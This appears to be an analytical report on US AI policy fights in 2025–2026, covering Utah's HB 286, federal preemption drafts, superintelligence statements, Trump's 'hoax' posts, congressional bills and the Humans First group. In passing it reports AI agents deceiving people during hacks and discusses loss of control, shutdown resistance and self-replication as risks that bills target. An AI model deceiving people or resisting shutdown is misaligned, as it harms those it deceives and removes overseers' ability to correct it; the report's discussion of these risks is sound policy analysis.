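Utah was the first serious test of the White House's promise to spare child-safety laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, drafted HB 286 with AI experts and child-safety groups and introduced it in January 2026, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children, along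 with summaries of their risk assessments. It therefore combined measures that AI safety advocates wanted with child protection, which was much more popular.

The bill was also fairly mild. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative defence of the bill, stressed that it created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue.

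On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which declared the administration "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill". The memo contains no reasons or suggested amendments, and it doesn't mention the exception for children.

When the bill reached the House floor days later, Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Utah Public Radio (2026) quotes Fiefia as saying that the company had rushed the chatbot out two weeks early "to beat a competitor" and had ignored its own safety protocols. His story includes the step about competition that populist broadcasters tend to leave out, though legislators could easily have heard it as only a story about children. It shows how a politician could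 explain that step to conservatives without mentioning superintelligence.

The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and the House never held a final vote. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Governor Spencer Cox had objected to the White House's interference. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had also objected, accusing David Sacks of "giving amnesty to Big Tech" in ARI's *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill*. Carson had adopted the word "amnesty," which Bannon and Mike Davis used on *War Room*. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure. They pointed to the exceptions in his own order, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

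The White House was not behind every failure in Utah that year. Its memo had not mentioned a separate bill on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that the chatbot bill and others on fake sexual images were still advancing in late February, while HB 286 was stuck. The administration seems to have cared mainly about rules for developers, which are also the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk.

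Republican officials succeeded against the moratorium in 2025 because they could praise Trump's budget bill and ask him to drop one small part of it. They failed in Utah, where legislators would have had to pass a bill that Trump's staff had told them in writing to abandon. Utah Policy reported that 90% of the state's voters supported the bill, but few voters anywhere choose candidates because of AI.

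The Illinois legislature, by contrast, passed a bill requiring developers of large models to plan against catastrophes and hire independent auditors. ABC News reports that support was nearly unanimous, so Republicans must have voted for it too. But Democrats run the state and had no reason to obey the White House.

### Senator Blackburn's framework

In December 2025, Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had doomed the moratorium, published a plan for a federal law called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office promised in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. She had named the first three groups when she turned against the moratorium.

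Blackburn's position changed less than it might seem. She had been willing to accept a five-year moratorium until she learned how little its exemptions protected. In The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*, she rejects a blanket moratorium because it would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Her bill would also override state laws, but with "strong federal guardrails".

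The main guardrail is a duty of care. AI developers would have to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, and AI platforms would have to assess their risks regularly. The draft she released in March 2026 would override state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and would "largely" override state laws on digital replicas of people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which she had fought to keep, regulates digital replicas, so whether it survives could depend on what "largely" means.

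*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), from another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, adds that the draft explicitly allows states to give greater protection than the federal law does. This seems hard to reconcile with the override, and courts would probably have to decide how the two fit together.

Blackburn told The Daily Signal that she would not give up the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act or the GUARD Act, a bill on children's use of AI companions. Cruz, whose committee would handle her framework, had promised to move the Kids Online Safety Act soon. She tried to strike a similar bargain with him in June 2025, but this one includes federal rules.

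Some people who worried about very advanced AI accepted those terms. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the bill for "preparing for AI systems of unprecedented scope and capability", according to *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future praised its "care and thoughtfulness" on preemption. The White House wanted much less regulation. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the administration's framework, also from March, as a broad override of state law with "light-touch" rules that existing agencies would apply.

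### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, who had promoted the moratorium in the House, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June.

The draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with revenues above $500 million would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They would also have to report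 accidents and submit to federally licensed auditors, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Both ends of the coalition opposed the override. Chip Roy, a staunchly conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of two labour unions gave it a "hard no". Carson called it a "generational mistake", and ARI had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing loss of control and wanted the audits, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

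*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (ARI, 2026) argues that development and use are hard to separate because developers do all the core safety work while building a model. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, the company could argue that the state is regulating development. The draft exempts rules on what happens after release, but a company might still try a lawsuit.

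Charlie Bullock, whose legal analysis with Mackenzie Arnold had helped to defeat the five-year moratorium, viewed the draft more favourably. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. He argues for a federal law mainly on grounds of competence. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, so auditors will have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences. California's law has a similar weakness, because a company can comply by publishing a plan that says very little, and Bullock gives xAI's plan as an example.

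He also thought an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the state laws that it replaced.

Obernolte and Trahan moved a long way towards this in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a much narrower override. States could not place new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They would keep general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. To people who fear losing control of AI, this power could matter more than any number of published plans.

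| Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws, broadly | Light rules through existing agencies |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models; most laws on digital replicas | Duty of care, risk assessments, protections for children |
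| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, licensed auditors, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | As in June, plus emergency orders |

The narrower override also divides the allies. A pastor or governor who wants to protect children from chatbots would lose almost nothing under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws matter chiefly to safety advocates, who have to judge whether the federal version is better. Someone like Roy, who objects to any override, would have to oppose the bill however good its safety rules were.

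In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the largest known donor to the Public First network, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would override some state laws and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic, which had opposed the 2025 moratorium, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

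### The governors' principles and the new Congress

In October 2026 Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and chair of the National Governors Association, began forming a bipartisan group on AI with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana. Moore said governors could not "just sit on our hands" while Washington did nothing (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Cox and Josh Stein, the Democratic governor of North Carolina, helped lead the group. *Governors Call for AI Action* (National Governors Association, 2026) announced the group's principles on 22 November.

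The governors' plan would have the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the plan calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and that the governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

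Safety advocates should welcome the reviews and reports, but the governors draw nearly the same line between developing AI and using it as the June draft that Carson fought. Cox had hinted at this distinction in 2025. In KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*, he agreed that a "hodgepodge" of state laws would hold the country back, and he defended Utah's approach partly because it did not tell companies how to develop their models. Republican governors resisted preemption to protect laws of that kind and never promised to defend a state's power to regulate the training of advanced AI.

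*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January as a result of the midterm elections. Their leaders will be able to keep a bare preemption bill from reaching a vote, so safety advocates will depend much less on Republicans to block one. Trahan has also changed her position. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which the FRONTIER Act would override only less protective state laws. This responds to Carson's complaint that the June draft turned a floor into a ceiling.

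To pass a law, Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must also survive a veto by Trump, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. Even bills with committee support can stall without a veto threat. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

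Republican allies are therefore most useful now for winning Trump's signature or the votes to override his veto. Trump has repeatedly asked for a single federal standard, and he would probably want broader preemption of state laws than Trahan's in return for signing. Safety advocates might accept that if the federal rules were strong enough, but Republicans who joined them to defend the states would have much less reason to agree.

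## Joint calls to halt superintelligence, and Trump's rejection of them

The opponents of preemption did not need to agree on an alternative, but since October 2025 the Future of Life Institute has tried to get much the same range of people to agree on one. It has published a one-sentence statement and a list of 33 principles for them to sign, and in September 2026 it brought many of them together on one stage in Washington.

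### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed. The religious signatories included Johnnie Moore, who had launched the ministers' letter to Trump that May; Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals; and Paolo Benanti, the priest who advises the Vatican on AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names about 25 of the best-known signatories, none of whom was a sitting Republican official or ran a leading AI company.

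Johnnie Moore's signature matters more than Bannon's because Moore's position had changed. The ministers' letter had insisted that America must win the race. In October Moore repeated the letter's line about machines that nobody can control, but added that creating them would be unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim was more guarded, objecting to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". A government could meet that objection by setting some parameters and letting the race continue.

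Turning Point USA, the conservative student organisation that Charlie Kirk founded, reported the statement without hostility when it had about 29,000 signatures. By July 2026 it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That is probably true, though the letter's brevity made it easier to gather such a broad group.

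The sentence leaves open who would impose the ban, who would judge whether scientists agreed, how anyone would measure public buy-in, and whether the United States should hold back if China did not. It is also a little unclear what would be banned. The institute's introduction to the statement describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while its announcement says "most cognitive tasks", and a company might reach the second level well before the first. A developer could also keep training stronger models and claim that none of them was superintelligent yet.

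The signatories interpret the call differently. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers to sign, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Such a requirement would be something like the approval process for new drugs. Johnnie Moore commented that superintelligence is immoral, and anyone who agrees with him has no obvious reason ever to lift the ban.

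The institute released a poll at the same time. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His version counts everyone who didn't endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race, presumably including people who weren't sure. The 64% figure is fairer and still a large majority.

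### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A coalition drafted the second, much longer text in a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January 2026. The institute published the text on 4 March.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes the demand for a ban on superintelligence among its 33 principles, with a small change. The October statement required scientists to agree that developers "will" build superintelligence safely. The declaration requires them to agree only that it "can be done safely and controllably". Scientists could accept that a careful team can do it and still expect a company in a hurry to fail. Safety advocates argue that competition prevents companies from being careful, so the new wording gives up an important part of the demand, whether or not the drafters meant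 it to.

Other principles are stricter and more specific than anything in the October statement. They bar companies from designing systems that can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or "autonomously self-improve". They also require pre-development review of highly autonomous systems by a body with the authority to prohibit them, and explicitly rule out "industry self-regulation". The self-improvement principle could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, one of his two main reasons was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

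Much of the rest deals with concerns the allies already had: companies must not exploit children's emotional attachments, AI should not supplant family or "faith communities", and nobody may grant AI legal personhood. The preamble, which the institute wrote itself, warns of an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Joe Allen had been giving the same warning on *War Room* for years. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies went further when he welcomed the principles, accusing both Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

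*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Bannon, Beck, Johnnie Moore and Kim all signed again, this time joined by organisations including Toscano's institute and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders. The announcement again highlighted no elected Republican. By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration.

The declaration has 33 principles, and nearly everyone could find one worth signing for, so a signature is poor evidence of support for any particular one. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, for example, supported the "spirit" of the principles and affirmed the five headings that group them, none of which mentions superintelligence. It then added eight policies of its own on collective bargaining and other labor issues. The Future of Life Institute still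 listed it among the declaration's supporters.

On 9 March the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This was the institute's most concrete success with a Republican official that month, though it had little to do with superintelligence.

The institute's March poll suggests it didn't need to shift its message so far away from superintelligence. Of 1,004 likely voters, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proved it safe. These figures don't show how strongly people felt, and earlier polls on that question were discouraging.

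### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) listed speakers including Marsha Blackburn, Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco and Walter Kim. Blackburn was the only Republican in Congress whom Curi named. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears, was also due to speak.

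This time there was no statement to sign. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported that both men thought unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington was moving too slowly, but they disagreed on policy. Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence, while Bannon wanted Trump to act by executive order. On China, Sanders called for a treaty and Bannon for cutting the country off from American technology, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

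Bannon's preference is in tension with the declaration he had signed, which calls for decisions about AI's role in transforming society to have democratic support rather than be made by "unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon could argue that Trump has this support because voters elected him, but Sanders could reply that they elected Congress too, and the declaration's text would not settle the disagreement.

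Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan promoted a third approach. She told the assembly that her bill with Jay Obernolte would put the Commerce Department in charge of AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The event also had a partisan problem. It took place seven weeks before the midterm elections. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios beforehand that she hoped Democrats would promise to make safety as important as innovation. Sanders said on stage that Trump's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing".

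Bannon spoke next. Shepard and Birnbaum report that he praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" and said that they had very different opinions of the president but were trying to rise above partisanship. He then accused the heads of AI companies of wanting to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits. Blaming the executives let him agree with Sanders about the danger without criticizing Trump for ignoring it, though avoiding that criticism had become harder the day before.

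### Trump's posts as a test of loyalty

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Trump answered on Monday with a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He said a conspiracy against AI and data centers was pleasing only China, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

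Trump also made the question personal by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the country already had. A Republican who asked for any other guardrail therefore seemed to be saying that Trump was not enough. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, on which Republicans had long been expected to take his side. The week before, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a word Tegmark had used against the industry on Beck's programme.

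Many Republicans did not join Trump in calling the risks of AI a "hoax". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was "a real thing" and that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic had seen. Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey also disagreed with Trump on the record, though more mildly.

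Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the safety argument. He described a "Terminator risk" that AI systems could become something like an independent species with non-human values and "no longer work for us", which is a fairly accurate explanation of loss of control. Marjorie Taylor Greene had used the Terminator films to argue only for states' rights.

The dozen or so lawmakers make up about one in twenty Republicans in Congress, and those who agreed to talk to MS NOW are not a representative sample. They also risked little, because Tillis was retiring, the House had left Washington until after the elections, and no vote was imminent. Rejecting the word "hoax" didn't commit them to much either. Tillis told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could "codify some of" the results. Still, open disagreement with Trump is unusual,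 and Cramer's remark suggests that he spoke out partly because he thought voters disagreed with Trump.

Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, reports that some other Republicans followed the president's lead, and Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. They distrusted the largest AI companies but not the technology, and they disbelieved the warnings because those companies were giving them. Safety advocates had hoped that suspicion of the companies would lead conservatives to support regulation.

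House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying the president had dismissed only the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson added that a catastrophe always seems to appear just before an election. Trump's posts had covered much more than extinction, but Johnson's narrower reading let Republicans agree with Trump and still favour some rules. Johnson had said that Congress would "potentially" need guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because he thought America would lose its edge over China.

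Bannon, by contrast, appeared beside Sanders the next day and publicly contradicted Trump about the danger, but he still asked Trump to fix it. He had done much the same in May, when he joined other Trump supporters in a letter to the president. In a statement Curi published on the morning of the posts, Bannon accused "the Oligarchs", but not the president, of lying about the dangers of acceleration. This approach probably protected his standing with Trump's voters, but it also made his plan depend entirely on Trump, who had just said that he was the only guardrail anyone needed.

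In July 2025 Bannon's side had needed Trump only to stay quiet about the moratorium, but now it needed him to reverse a position he had stated in capital letters. Polls are inconclusive on whether Republican voters followed Trump, so it's hard to say how much pressure Bannon could put on him.

### The bills in Congress

Josh Hawley, the Senate's most prominent populist on this issue, sponsored a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. No other proposal with a populist Republican sponsor deals so directly with what safety advocates fear. Hawley promoted it without attacking the president. He told Roll Call he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

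Two bills with Republican sponsors concerned "kill switches", which shut a system down in an emergency. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would require one for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Kennedy's version would leave the companies in control of the switch. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he planned to seek unanimous consent for it on 16 September, a procedure that any senator can block. He chose such a modest bill because he thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the elections and probably after them.

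Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a far more ambitious bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Companies would have to pause their most advanced work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules, and would then need its approval to deploy such systems. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

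The bill is stricter than the October statement and covers many questions that the statement left open. Its ban would be permanent, whereas the statement's would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). AI agents had already deceived people during that summer's hacks, so this provision could apply to existing models, depending on how regulators interpret it. Given these differences, Bannon could have signed the statement and opposed the bill without contradicting himself.

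Sanders and Casar announced no Republican cosponsor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he wasn't opposed to strong measures in general. But an organisation that recruits conservatives would have struggled to persuade them to support a new federal department designed by two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

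The table sets the joint texts beside the bills.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would be in charge | Named supporters on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public accepts it | Not specified | Bannon, Beck, Johnnie Moore, Kim |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Ban it until scientists agree it can be safe and the public accepts it; 32 other principles | Not specified | The same four, plus the Institute for Family Studies |
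| Kennedy's bill | Require a kill switch | The companies | Kennedy |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Test models for risks including loss of control | Energy Department | Hawley |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a kill switch and allow forced shutdowns | Department of Homeland Security | Moran |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence permanently; pause the most advanced AI until rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | None at its launch |

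Bannon and Beck could support a ban as long as it put nobody in charge. Each of the bills names an authority, and counting Trahan's, they name five different ones. The Republican sponsors' bills also fall far short of the ban in the statement, since none would stop a company from trying to build superintelligence.

### The White House accord

On 15 September, the day of the assembly, Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" the heads of the AI companies. They met at the White House two weeks later. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump.

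Under the accord described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promises to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor check whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee the enterprise. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

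Safety advocates had wanted outside audits for years. But these terms let the auditor check a company's controls, not stop a dangerous model. The Pro-Human Declaration had asked for overseers with that power and had explicitly rejected self-regulation. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

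The accord shows that Trump felt he had to respond to something he had called a hoax two weeks earlier. The assembly can hardly be the reason, because Johnson announced that same day that a meeting was planned. The executives' own warnings, the summer's hacks and the approaching elections are more likely causes. The result was close to what Tillis and Johnson had suggested, with the industry policing itself first and perhaps some legislation afterwards. Republicans who had objected to Trump's use of the word "hoax" could now agree with him about the remedy, while Bannon and the Future of Life Institute got nothing they had asked for.

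By December 2026 Congress had passed neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Sanders–Casar bill. Both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. American companies can still legally try to build superintelligence. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology.

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and asked Congress to write the new term into law. He had complained the week before that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order doesn't prevent a ban, because a bill can define its own terms, as Sanders and Casar's does. But people who adopt the government's term could now mistake a call to prohibit superintelligence for a call to prohibit all AI, which few Americans want.

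## Humans First, a conservative group started by an AI safety organisation

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research nonprofit with a lobbying arm, started a campaign group called Humans First, with conservatives on its staff. This went further than the Future of Life Institute's work with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who only signed its texts. Within months, critics on the right attacked Humans First for its links to the AI safety movement, and some progressives were uneasy about the conservatives it had recruited.

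### How the group began

By May 2025, Joe Allen was describing his view of AI as "Humans First". That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS, and he told Transformer that they began discussing a new group in the summer. Allen wanted to unite Bannon's listeners with disaffected liberals. Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy work at CAIS, said in a personal capacity that both organisations objected to an elite making all the decisions about AI.

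In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, confirmed in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated Humans First and given it a start-up loan, which the group would repay from donations.

People at CAIS also asked others in AI safety who could lead the conservative side. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer. He had been an organiser for the Tea Party, the right-wing protest movement that began in 2009, and she was another of its veterans.

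Kremer helped organise some of the Tea Party's earliest protests and chaired a group that ran national bus tours. She was among the first to promote the false theory that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. After Trump lost the 2020 election, her group Women for America First organised a bus tour that led to the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. She helped obtain the permit for the rally but took no part in the attack on the Capitol that followed. She still believes the election was stolen, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

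Steinhauser said he recommended her because she could handle the media and inspire people to act. Her record also made it very hard to call her disloyal to Trump, which mattered for a group that would criticise his AI policy. But it was bound to put off many of the progressives Humans First also wanted to attract.

### The launch and the split

Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its progressive wing. Allen became a senior fellow.

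The group held at least nine town halls that month, starting with four in Florida, according to Spitfire News, an independent outlet whose reporter attended one in New York. In Florida, Kremer led a delegation to the office of the state House speaker, who was refusing to hold a vote on Ron DeSantis's AI bill of rights. The group's main national campaign asked politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 technology companies or their largest investors.

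About 75 people came to the New York meeting, which was held in a Manhattan church. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing campaigns, while Allen sat in a back corner. The speakers suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, so the group was still making the safety argument openly.

Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared an essay that called Humans First a front for the safety movement. His post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

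A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that a joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and right use different vocabularies and work in completely different ways. She told Transformer that people in a movement also have to trust each other, which is difficult when one side voted for Trump and the other for Harris.

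Transformer judged that the attacks from the right also played a significant role. Sacks and Marc Andreessen, both critics of the group, had influence with Trump, who tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. This is compatible with Kremer's explanation, since conservatives had less reason to trust Humans First once Sacks had publicised its ties to the left.

Allen left because of the split. He had wanted a movement outside the parties, even though he conceded that it might be a pipe dream. He had the longest record on AI of any conservative in Humans First, which used his slogan.

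Most of the people who joined Kremer came from Trump's campaigns and the movement around them. Sarah Makin had been a senior adviser in Trump's first administration, and Chris Barron had spoken for his 2016 campaign in the media. Cathy Latham, the new Texas director, had signed alternate electoral ballots in 2020 declaring that Trump had won Georgia.

The progressive wing was supposed to become a separate organisation, but by August the separation was incomplete and McCoy had left. Transformer found that the rebranding inflamed critics on the right.

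### The May 2026 letter

On 15 May Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by Bannon and about 60 others. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems (the most advanced AI models) before companies deploy them. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that they said such systems could soon assist with bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that they compared this approval to the rules for nuclear materials and aircraft.

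This demand went further than most of the Republican bills of 2026. A government that can refuse approval can block a model, but only after the company has trained it. The examples Axios quotes are mainly about people misusing AI, which the public also fears more than AI acting on its own.

The signatories were less uniformly populist than the label "MAGA allies" suggests. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Van Beek's presence means that safety advocates took part directly as well as offering support from outside.

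The White House was already working on an executive order about testing when the letter arrived. Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the order, which would have let companies submit models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump by phone. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later president could make it compulsory.

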